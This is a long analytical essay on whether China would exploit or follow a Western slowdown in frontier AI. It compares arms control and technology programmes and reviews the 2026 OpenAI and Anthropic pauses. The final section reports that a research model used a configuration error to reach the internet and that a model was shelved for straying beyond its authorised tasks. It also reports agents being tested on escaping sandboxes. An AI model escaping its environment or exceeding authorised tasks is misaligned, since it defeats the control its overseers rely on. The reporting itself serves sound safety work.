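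Over the next three decades China built the world's largest force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's rocket force would have broken the treaty if China had been a member. In 2025 the Pentagon counted 300 Chinese launchers for the longer-range types alone, 50 more than a year earlier. Most of China's regional missiles carry conventional warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has roughly 100 nuclear warheads for them.

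The United States left the treaty in August 2019. It mainly blamed a Russian missile that it said broke the rules, but it also complained that the treaty didn't limit China's missiles. China refused to join a wider version, under which it would have had to give up most of its missiles while the United States kept similar ones on ships and aircraft.

Beijing would probably have built many of these missiles anyway, because it wanted to threaten Taiwan and keep American forces away from the island. The treaty made them more valuable by barring Washington and Moscow from answering with ground-launched missiles of their own. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that China would use Western restraint to take the lead.

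### Destroying satellites

The Soviet Union last tested its anti-satellite weapon in 1982 and announced a moratorium the following year. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in 1985. Congress then stopped further tests of that kind, and no country destroyed a satellite for more than twenty years.

On 11 January 2007 China hit one of its old weather satellites with a missile, scattering more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. It had been calling for a treaty against weapons in space for years. The American armed forces relied heavily on satellites for communications and targeting, so a weapon against them was very useful to a weaker opponent. No treaty banned such tests, and the United States under George W. Bush did not want one. China may have hoped the test would persuade the Bush administration to support a treaty, but it did not say so, and it confirmed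 the test only twelve days later.

The United States shot down one of its own failing satellites in 2008, and India and Russia destroyed satellites of their own in 2019 and 2021. In April 2022 the United States promised to carry out no more tests that destroy satellites with missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all countries to make the same promise. China voted against the resolution, objecting that it left countries free to develop, build and use these weapons, and that it suited a country that had already tested its own.

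China is not known to have destroyed another satellite since 2007, though it has tested related missiles without hitting one. It has many satellites of its own that debris could damage. So it has held back in practice while refusing to promise that it would, and its votes alone don't show this restraint.

### Plutonium and uranium for warheads

The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium by 1988. Russia stopped making weapons plutonium in 1994, and Britain and France announced their own halts soon afterwards. China had also stopped, but unlike the other four, it never declared a moratorium. Estimates of when it stopped range from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s.

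China probably wasn't responding to its rivals when it stopped producing material for nuclear weapons. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping wanted the military nuclear industry to do civilian work, and China had enough material for a small arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate by independent specialists that in 2023 China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons. The United States and Russia each had tens of tonnes of plutonium for weapons, so a halt by all three left China far behind. Around 2000, China also held up negotiations on a treaty to end production because it wanted talks on weapons in space at the same time.

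China's halt in making plutonium for weapons may be ending. It is building two fast-breeder reactors, which can make plutonium as they generate power, and plants to extract the plutonium from used fuel. China says the reactors are civilian, and some experts consider them an inefficient way to make material for bombs. By one estimate, the reactors could supply 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 100 warheads. China's present stocks should already be enough for about 1,000. China also stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2017.

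### Blinding lasers, germs and gas

In 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes from kilometres away. That autumn the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently, and an international conference adopted a protocol banning them. China ratified the protocol in 1998, more than ten years before the United States did. The ban allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and in 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of aiming one at American pilots, which China denied. China lost little by giving up blinding lasers, since they were unlikely to decide a war.

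China took much longer to join the ban on biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and a convention banning them opened for signature in 1972. China complained that the convention did not explicitly ban their use and had no proper way to verify compliance. The second complaint was sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. China joined in 1984, as it was opening up to the world and joining other international agreements. It says it has never had biological weapons. The American government believes it had them before 1984 and has questioned whether it gave up the whole programme.

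China accepted limits on chemical weapons as its rivals did. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1990 to stop making them and destroy most of their stocks. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the day it opened in January 1993, and ratified it on the same day as the United States in April 1997. It declared former production sites and let inspectors in, although it had long been wary of foreign inspections. China also stood to gain from joining, because countries outside the convention would have had trouble trading in certain chemicals, and members must clean up chemical weapons they have left in other countries. Japan left between 700,000 and 2 million such weapons in China, according to the Wikipedia article *China and weapons of mass destruction*.

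### A small arsenal beside two huge ones

Although China built up missiles that its rivals had given up, it did not try to match their nuclear arsenals for most of its history as a nuclear power. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. About twenty years later, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that China had some 200. Since its first nuclear test, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It still appears to store nearly all its warheads separately from their missiles, so it would need time to prepare most of them for launch.

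American intelligence repeatedly overestimated how fast China would build nuclear warheads. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. These officials assumed China would build as many warheads as it could, and many people make a similar assumption about AI.

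By the 2000s at least, China was keeping its arsenal small by choice. Before then, it might have lacked the means to do more. Hua (1998) explained its missile programmes largely by its limited money and technology, and by changes in its foreign policy. But in 1996 the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* that China could already make its forces two to three times as large. It did not do so for many years, even as its economy grew several times over.

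The size of China's nuclear arsenal had little to do with American or Soviet restraint. China kept its arsenal small while the superpowers built tens of thousands of weapons, and did not reduce it when they cut their stocks by more than four-fifths. It continued at its own pace toward a low target. Similarly, a China that wanted only good-enough AI would be no more likely to slow down because America had.

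### The build-up since 2020

China has abandoned its low target for nuclear warheads. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that it has about 620. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives the same figure, though Kristensen and Korda contribute to both estimates. The Pentagon also puts the total in the low 600s and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030, although it thinks production has slowed recently. It no longer repeats its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035.

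The evidence for warheads is weaker than the evidence for missile silos, which show up on satellite images. Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three northern fields, and it is adding 30 more in the mountains. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 of the northern silos, while SIPRI says hundreds. Kristensen and colleagues reach a total above 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos.

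From 2011 to February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and China built up its arsenal while that limit was in force. Both rivals had far more warheads than China throughout. Even a Chinese stockpile of 1,000 would be about a quarter the size of either of theirs, according to SIPRI.

Specialists disagree about why. M. Taylor Fravel, Henrik Stålhane Hiim and Magnus Langset Trøan think China feared threatening changes in American nuclear strategy and might show restraint if Washington did. The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back* replies that the same approach failed with the Soviet Union. According to a 2026 Semafor summary, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao thinks Chinese leaders came to believe that looking weak invited American pressure, and wanted to undermine America's confidence in its dominance.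 If Zhao is right, American restraint alone would not remove the motive, because Beijing would still want to look strong.

China has been slow to negotiate. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The sales were unrelated to the risks the talks were meant to reduce, and Beijing could break off talks on AI for a similar reason.

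When New START expired in February 2026, China expressed regret and urged Washington to resume talks with Moscow. The Straits Times' *Expiration of US-Russia arms treaty regrettable, says China* reported that China declined to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its forces were not on the same level. Trump rejected a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits for the time being, so the United States was offering China little restraint to match.

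China's position may have softened by November. According to Trump, China had said it would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, roughly half the American stockpile. He told Fox News that this would be "a hard thing". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's own statement did not repeat the usual condition that America and Russia must make deep cuts before China negotiates. If Trump's account is right, China is willing to stop building, but only in return for a very large American cut.

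Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, devotes one sentence to the dialogue and sets no limits. The leaders gave no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the outcome "useful but woefully insufficient". The three countries have held talks on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on any cuts.

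### Learning, bargaining or strategy?

In his 1996 article *Learning versus Adaptation*, Johnston offered two explanations for the change in China's arms control policy. China's leaders might have learned, coming to believe that limits on weapons could make China safer, or they might only have adapted, wanting the same things as before but finding it useful to look cooperative. He thought adaptation explained most of the change. China tended to join agreements that required little of it, and to avoid or weaken those that limited weapons it cared about.

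The test ban fits this explanation badly, because it froze China's knowledge of warhead design far behind America's. In a later book, *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that Chinese leaders cared about their country's reputation and did not want to wreck a treaty that most of the world supported. That would help explain why their July 1996 statement addressed the countries without nuclear weapons.

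Evan Medeiros gives more weight to American bargaining in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a study of China's exports of nuclear and missile technology. In 1997, for example, China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and Washington allowed American companies to sell China civilian reactors. His earlier *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001) traces how arms control grew from a small part of US-China relations in the early 1980s into a more important one. He also found that Chinese officials and experts gradually came to see some of these exports as bad for China. But promising not to sell a weapon to Iran is a smaller sacrifice than promising not to build it, so his account is stronger evidence of what incentives can achieve than of China's willingness to limit its own forces.

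Fravel's *Active Defense* (2019), a study of Chinese strategy, finds that China changed its plans for conventional war when warfare changed and the Party's leaders were united. Its nuclear strategy stayed much the same because top leaders kept control of it and wanted only to be able to survive an attack and strike back. A few hundred warheads were enough while China was confident that some would survive, but the same strategy would require more if American missiles became more accurate and missile defences improved. On this view, China decides how many weapons to build based on what its rivals could do to it, and has no reason to stop just because they have.

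These explanations can all be partly right, but they suggest different ways of getting China to match a slowdown. Johnston's suggests pressure from other countries, and Medeiros's suggests offering China something in return. Fravel's suggests the United States would have to convince Beijing that China could stop without becoming vulnerable.

### Matched, joined late, ignored or exploited

In the table, "matched" means that China stopped at about the same time as its rivals, and "joined late" means that it stopped years after them. "Ignored" means that the rivals' limits made little difference to what China did, and "exploited" means that China gained an advantage by building what they had given up.

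| Case | China's response | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Joined late | It had finished its main tests, and a treaty would bind all five powers |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Exploited | They suited a war over Taiwan |
| Destroying satellites | Ignored until 2007, has held back since | American forces depended on satellites, but debris harms everyone |
| Making material for warheads | Matched without a pledge, now in doubt | It had enough for a small arsenal |
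| Blinding lasers | Matched | They had little military value |
| Biological weapons | Joined late | It distrusted the treaty, then opened up to the world |
| Chemical weapons | Matched | Trade, and Japan's abandoned weapons |
| Cuts in warheads | Ignored | Its arsenal was already far smaller |

Some of these codes are debatable. China's faster nuclear testing before 1996 could count as exploiting the moratoria, and the halt in plutonium production may have been a coincidence. But even on a generous reading, China never promptly gave up a weapon it valued just because its rivals had. It most clearly matched their limits under treaties that applied the same rules to everyone and banned weapons it could do without. Frontier AI is more like the missiles, because China expects to gain a great deal from it.

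Weapons are easier to give up than commercial technologies. Only governments can lawfully buy nuclear warheads, so a halt doesn't disappoint customers or cost companies revenue. A country can also have enough warheads to deter an attack, whereas a company can nearly always earn more from a better AI model. China could stop nuclear testing in 1996 partly because it had a working warhead, but AI developers have no comparable point at which their work is finished. The United States kept all its warheads when it stopped testing, but its lead in AI would shrink with every month of a slowdown. China would therefore have more to gain from continuing than it did in the 1990s.

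Fear of losing control of frontier AI could give China's leaders a reason to stop that they never had with nuclear tests. Those tests did not risk a catastrophe that would destroy China too, so it could carry on for four years at little risk to itself. Fear of debris may have had a similar effect on a small scale, by discouraging China from destroying more satellites.

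## Do China's large technology programmes follow the American pace?

Few treaties limit civilian technology, so China's leaders have been free to decide when to start building satellites, spacecraft or new kinds of reactor, how fast to go and when to stop. Those decisions help to show how much American progress influences the pace of China's programmes. If China mostly starts programmes because the United States has started them, a Western slowdown could make frontier AI seem less urgent to China's leaders. If China keeps its own schedule, a slowdown would change little. If it tends to continue work that Americans abandon, a slowdown would give it a chance to lead.

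### Threats, Sputnik and the bomb

Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, traces the decision to China's confrontations with the United States in the 1950s. President Dwight Eisenhower publicly threatened China with nuclear strikes in March 1955 (Kulacki 2020, *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58*). His threat came too late to prompt the decision, but it must have reinforced it. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo that China needed the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied".

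The United States already had more than 2,000 nuclear warheads when Mao decided to build a bomb. He was responding to the threat America posed to China, and he would have wanted a bomb even if America had stopped making them.

Mao also continued after losing foreign help. According to the historians Shen and Xia, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed in 1954 to help China with nuclear energy because he needed Mao's support in a domestic power struggle. The second Taiwan crisis, in 1958, unnerved Soviet leaders. In June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew a promise to give China a model bomb, and by August 1960 he had recalled all the Soviet specialists. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American intelligence analysts could not explain where the uranium had come from, because they thought China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou had not been running long enough to produce it.

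China's missile programme predates the space race. The engineer Qian Xuesen proposed an aerospace industry that would build rockets and missiles, and the government included his proposal in its science plan for 1956 to 1967 (Cheng 2025, *China and the New Moon Race*). China's satellite programme began later, in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Seven months after the launch, Mao decided that China should have a satellite too. He wanted it to weigh two tonnes and mocked the first American satellite as a chicken's egg.

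After Sputnik in 1957, China set itself the goal of launching a satellite, but it did not launch its first until April 1970. In *A Place for One's Mat*, a history of the space programme based on Chinese accounts and interviews, Kulacki and Lewis (2009) attribute much of the delay to political turmoil and poverty at home.

### Star Wars and the 863 Program

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". His speech started an argument among Chinese officials and scientists. Some thought that SDI was really meant to advance American technology and the American economy, and that China needed its own high-technology drive. Others wanted to stick to modest projects with quick returns until the country was richer. Neither side won the argument for three years, so policy stayed the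 same.

On 3 March 1986, four senior weapons scientists bypassed the bureaucracy by sending Deng Xiaoping a letter through his son-in-law, who had shared an office with one of them. The letter referred directly to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and the reactions it would cause around the world. Two days later, Deng told the premier not to delay. Some 200 experts spent four months on a plan, which the Politburo's Standing Committee approved in October. It became known as the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter.

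When officials asked one of the four scientists for a budget, he suggested 10 million yuan. The government authorised 10 billion, spread over many years, which was about half of China's annual defence budget at the time. The money went to seven fields, including life sciences, information technology and space.

RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009) instead describes the letter as a warning that decades of military priorities had crippled civilian science. The two accounts are compatible, because the scientists may have worried mostly about Chinese science and used SDI to make their case urgent. Deng also insisted that civilian uses come first, an odd priority for a programme meant to counter a missile shield. Feigenbaum's *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* (1999) credits China's bomb makers with remaking Beijing's priorities and institutions. The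 bomb makers had an interest in the outcome, as American AI companies do when they cite China.

The Clinton administration ended SDI, the project that had alarmed Beijing, in 1993 and turned to more limited missile defences. China's 863 Program continued until 2016. A Western slowdown in AI might likewise come too late to undo Chinese programmes that American progress had already set off.

China also developed its own version of an American weapon from the same period, the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon with less blast and more radiation. According to Ray (2015), China took an interest in 1977, when the weapon was causing controversy in the West, and tested one in September 1988. Declassified American intelligence and Chinese press reports contain no evidence that China deployed it. Ray suggests that China was building a "technology reserve", meaning that it learned to make a weapon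 its rival had but put off deploying it.

A technology reserve in AI would mean training a very capable model without releasing it. But a model that could escape human control might be dangerous even before its release, unlike a bomb design, which does little harm locked in a safe.

### A navigation system of its own

American forces used the Global Positioning System (GPS) effectively in the Gulf War of 1991. Two years later the US Navy pursued the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe*, which Washington wrongly suspected of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and Chinese officials became aware that the United States could deny them GPS. In 1994 Beijing approved its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou.

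BeiDou already existed as a project in 1996, so the Taiwan Strait crisis that year cannot have started it, contrary to a popular story, though it may well have led to more funding. During the crisis, China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan and supposedly lost track of two because the Americans had disrupted GPS. A retired Chinese officer told Minnie Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, that this had prompted China to build its own system. Andrews, writing for a Chinese business school, calls the incident "alleged" and dates the first plans to the 1980s. South China Morning Post's *Was China’s military modernisation driven by its ‘humiliation’ in 1996?* says only that GPS disruption "is thought to be" the cause.

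BeiDou achieved global coverage in 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational. If the United States had stopped improving GPS in 1996, China would still have wanted its own system, because the United States could still have switched GPS off. China has similar worries about depending on American chips, and a pause in training frontier models would not ease them.

Beijing had already chosen independence over speed with communications satellites. It tried to buy one from American companies, but the negotiations failed. Its engineers then insisted on developing a liquid-hydrogen engine, although they could have launched sooner with technology they had mastered. The satellite reached its orbit in April 1984, four years after the date in China's original international filing.

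### Astronauts and the Moon

China's first attempt to put a person in space began in 1966, at the height of the superpowers' race to the Moon. By 1971 twenty air force pilots were training for a flight planned for 1973. That September the defence minister, Lin Biao, who had close ties to the air force, died in a plane crash while fleeing after an alleged plot against Mao. Mao disbanded the astronaut corps, and the project continued with hardly any money. Deng cancelled it in August 1978, saying that China "should not participate in the space race" and should concentrate on practical satellites.

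Experts in the 863 Program revived the idea of crewed spaceflight in 1987 because they wanted a permanent space station, which they saw as a mark of a great power. Opponents replied that repeating what the Americans and Soviets had done decades earlier would have no political value, and that neither country had got the military or scientific returns it expected. The dispute lasted more than five years. According to Kulacki and Lewis, Premier Li Peng said that nobody could call crewed spaceflight a wise decision, but that China had to make it. The leadership approved the programme on 21 September 1992.

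China's crewed space programme had three stages: a crewed spacecraft, a small space laboratory and finally a station. China flew its first astronaut in October 2003, launched laboratories in 2011 and 2016, and sent the first crew to its Tiangong station in 2021. Oman Observer's *Moon race* (2026) notes that the United States shut China out of the International Space Station in 2011. But China had been planning its own station since 1992, so the exclusion only removed an alternative to a goal it already had.

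The United States could not launch its own astronauts between the space shuttle's last flight in July 2011 and May 2020. China had flown three crewed missions in the eight years before this gap and flew three more during it. It sped up only in 2021, when its space station was ready for crews, and has since flown about two a year. So China did not rush to take advantage, partly because it was still developing the large rocket it needed for the station. However, the United States had not abandoned space, as its astronauts kept flying to the International Space Station on Russian spacecraft.

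The two countries' plans for landing people on the Moon also show little sign of moving together.

| Year | American target | Chinese target |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | By 2020 | None |
| 2010 | Cancelled | None |
| 2019 | 2024 | No official date |
| 2023 | 2025 | By 2030 |
| 2026 | 2028 | By 2030 |

In January 2008 the head of NASA, Mike Griffin, said he would be surprised if Americans returned to the Moon before the Chinese arrived, according to The Space Review. Chinese officials had said a few months earlier that they had no timetable for a crewed landing. Burke writes in *The real space race* that the Chinese Academy of Sciences later forecast a crewed landing around 2030 and crewed exploration of Mars around 2050. Dates that far apart suggest that China was planning for the long term more than rushing.

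China has kept its target of landing astronauts on the Moon by 2030, while the American target has slipped. In April 2025 China's space agency said tests of the rocket, crew carrier and lander were on schedule, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s moon shot*. *China on Track to Land Taikonauts on Moon by 2030* reports that NASA sent four astronauts on a lunar mission in the spring of 2026 and still hopes to land a crew before China does. If the Chinese government were set on winning, it might have brought its date forward as the Americans fell behind, though it may have been unable to, since rockets and landers take years to build.

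China can also hurry without a foreign rival. In 1997 its crewed spacecraft was eighteen months late, and managers feared that the leadership would lose patience if nothing flew by 1999, the fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic. They converted a ground-test capsule for the first uncrewed flight and cut engine testing well below the normal requirements, and the flight succeeded. A Western slowdown would not change deadlines like this one, because they come from Chinese politics.

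### A reactor the Americans dropped

The thorium molten-salt reactor is the clearest example of China carrying on with a technology the United States had abandoned. It dissolves its fuel in hot liquid salt instead of packing it into solid rods. Thorium, a common metal, cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but inside the reactor it absorbs neutrons and turns into a kind of uranium that can.

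Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran an experimental molten-salt reactor from 1965 to 1969, though it never put thorium in the fuel. The US government ended the programme in the 1970s, largely because it preferred a different design, and left the research publicly available. Engineers in Shanghai also worked on molten-salt reactors in the early 1970s before switching to ordinary water-cooled reactors.

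The Chinese Academy of Sciences took up molten-salt reactors again in January 2011 with a programme worth 3 billion yuan, or $444 million. The academy claimed to have the world's largest national effort and hoped to own all the intellectual property, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten-salt reactor cleared for start up*. The programme's budget was less than 1 per cent of what Alibaba later planned to invest in AI over three years.

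Construction of a test reactor at Wuwei, on the edge of the Gobi Desert, began in September 2018 and was due to finish in 2024. *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel* (World Nuclear News) says that workers reportedly finished in August 2021 and that the reactor got its operating licence in June 2023. The early finish is doubtful, because *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor* (Wu and Li, 2025) says that construction began in 2020 and that workers were installing equipment until 2022. The reactor reached full power in June 2024, and its operators loaded thorium that October.

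In November 2025 the Shanghai institute that runs the reactor announced that thorium inside it had turned into uranium. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Achieves Thorium-uranium Nuclear Fuel Conversion in Molten-salt Reactor* (2025) calls this the first such conversion in a thorium molten-salt reactor and says it confirms the technology is feasible. The reactor produces only 2 megawatts of heat, over a thousand times less than a large power station, so China leads only at the experimental stage and does not yet have an industry. The reactor was still running in March 2026, according to the software company AVEVA's *China’s TMSR-LF1 fuses two nuclear breakthroughs in one reactor* (2026).

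China took the lead in this reactor design after the United States stopped working on it. But nearly forty years passed between the end of the American programme and the start of the Chinese one, and American leaders had dropped the design because they preferred another, not out of restraint. China didn't treat the American exit as a temporary opportunity. Frontier AI offers much larger and quicker rewards, so Chinese companies would hardly wait that long. Still, the reactor shows that published American research can help China long after Americans have stopped adding to it.

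### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the shock that the Soviet satellite gave Americans. The investor Kai-Fu Lee instead applies the term to AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The State Council published its national AI plan two months later. A plan of that scope takes longer than that to write, so Ke Jie's defeat probably drew attention to a decision officials had already made.

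The White House published reports on AI in October 2016, nine months before the Chinese plan. According to *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), both governments wanted more long-term research funding, closer work between companies and the state, more trained people, and measures against AI's risks to society. The article says a reader could imagine the Chinese drafters with the American reports on their desks.

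But such recommendations are common in technology policy, and China had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, five months before the White House reports. AlphaGo's first victory, two months before that plan, may have influenced it. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a later briefing for senior officials that lists the AI strategies of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia before China's. Officials seem to have seen AI as something all the major powers were planning for, and America as the most important of several examples.

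China also kept to its plan when the US government gave AI less attention. The Trump administration took office in January 2017 but did not launch its own AI initiative until February 2019. By then, Chinese ministries and local governments had spent a year and a half carrying out a programme that resembled the Obama administration's ideas.

### After ChatGPT

Chinese companies changed what they were doing within months of ChatGPT's release. Alibaba showed a chatbot in April 2023, soon after Baidu, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were both founded that year. Chinese developers had already been building large models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one ten times as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, but that too came a year after the American model. Chinese developers then learned from ChatGPT that ordinary people would use such a system.

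The state moved more slowly. In 2023 it issued its rules for chatbots, and the "AI Plus" guidelines on adoption followed two years later.

The table shows how long the Chinese state took to respond to foreign events that writers often call turning points.

| Foreign event | Chinese decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Satellite programme, May 1958 | 7 months |
| Reagan's SDI speech, March 1983 | 863 Program, October 1986 | 43 months |
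| Gulf War, early 1991 | BeiDou, 1994 | about 3 years |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | "AI Plus" guidelines, August 2025 | 33 months |

These gaps don't prove that each event caused the decision that followed, and some would change if measured to a different decision. Using the May 2016 plan, for instance, would cut AlphaGo's gap to two months. Even so, major national programmes have usually taken more than a year to follow. If Beijing lowered its priorities as slowly as it has usually raised them, a one-year Western slowdown would be over before official plans changed.

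### Would China feel less urgency, or see an opening?

Kulacki and Lewis found that fear of falling behind drove China's space programme more than any hope of making the Party popular. Chinese engineers spoke of earning "a place for one's mat", roughly a seat at the table, which many countries can have at once. According to Kulacki and Lewis, China takes its technical cues from whichever country leads, usually the United States. If Chinese leaders think about AI this way, a Western slowdown would give them time to catch up and less reason to hurry once they had.

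But China was far behind in space for most of that history and could only hope to catch up. Under the 863 Program, scientists were told to narrow the gap and also to look for fields where China could make a breakthrough. The 2017 AI plan went further and aimed to put China in front. China may have wanted to join the leaders while it was weak and still want to pass them once it can, and it is much closer to doing so in AI than it was in space in 1992.

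Taking cues from America could also make China more cautious. In February 2003, eight months before China's first crewed flight, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew of seven. President Jiang Zemin said that exploration would go on. Chinese managers had planned to send up two astronauts for three days but sent one for a single day. *Columbia* was at most one reason for the change, because a Russian capsule's bad landing, a deadly rocket explosion in Brazil and the SARS epidemic in Beijing also came before the flight. If America slowed AI development after a serious accident, Chinese developers might similarly become more careful without stopping.

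These cases are not a reliable basis for estimating how likely China is to follow the American pace. Historians and journalists write more about programmes that succeeded than about those that were abandoned, and anyone looking for a Chinese answer to an American project can usually find one. One abandoned effort was a missile-defence programme that China closed in 1980, four years after the United States had shut down its only working site. That looks more like following an American retreat than exploiting it, but money was short in both countries and the timing may be a coincidence. Much of the evidence also comes from Chinese histories that were politically vetted, as Kulacki and Lewis warn, and stories of a national humiliation and a heroic response are easy to get approved.

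The role of companies makes AI harder to compare with the earlier programmes. The Chinese state built the bomb, the satellites and the test reactor, so it could set their pace or cancel them. In AI, Chinese technology companies had invested heavily "well before the government set targets", according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. They also react to American products within months. During a Western slowdown, they would have fewer new American models to imitate and have to take more of the research risks themselves, but they could also win customers from rivals whose products had stopped improving. The Chinese government might feel less urgency while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI saw their best chance to lead.

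## How did China respond when American laboratories slowed in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, two American laboratories held back some of their own work, which gave Chinese companies a limited chance to race ahead. This is the closest so far to a direct test of the claim that China would take the lead if the West slowed AI. The strength of the test depends first on how much the laboratories slowed.

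### What slowed, and for how long

OpenAI announced in August that it had slowed down because developing and testing more capable models inside the company had become riskier. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models meant for release. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. In late September The Wall Street Journal reported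 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in tests the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped some work for several weeks. The longer delay is to pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue, that dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security, and that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

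| Company and date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking skill, and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
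| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

The leaders of both companies published essays on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But if they are that close, one company's slowdown delays the frontier by less than it delays that company, because another can soon take the lead.

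ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones, going by release dates. Even if every American laboratory had stopped for six weeks, China would have closed only a fifth of that gap.

Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, two days into its own pause and about an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining date or will see the new one. Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had already told investors about the delay in its 26 October share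 prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

### What the foreign ministry and the state press said

The foreign ministry responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. In the remarks that The Straits Times and Qi quote, he didn't say whether Chinese developers should slow down.

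State newspapers went further, with Global Times accusing Amodei on 13 September of proposing a quiet AI Cold War that would widen the American lead through technical barriers and regulation, according to Exame (2026). China Daily's editorial the next day said the American executives wanted to hold China back, win friendlier policies at home and keep investors excited about American AI. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes China Daily as calling for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

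The newspapers had good reason to connect the slowdown with containment. Chinese readers learned of Amodei's plan to slow American AI from an essay in which he also called for chip controls to slow Chinese AI. On 30 November he again called for slower development while backing three bills to tighten export controls. One of the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad.

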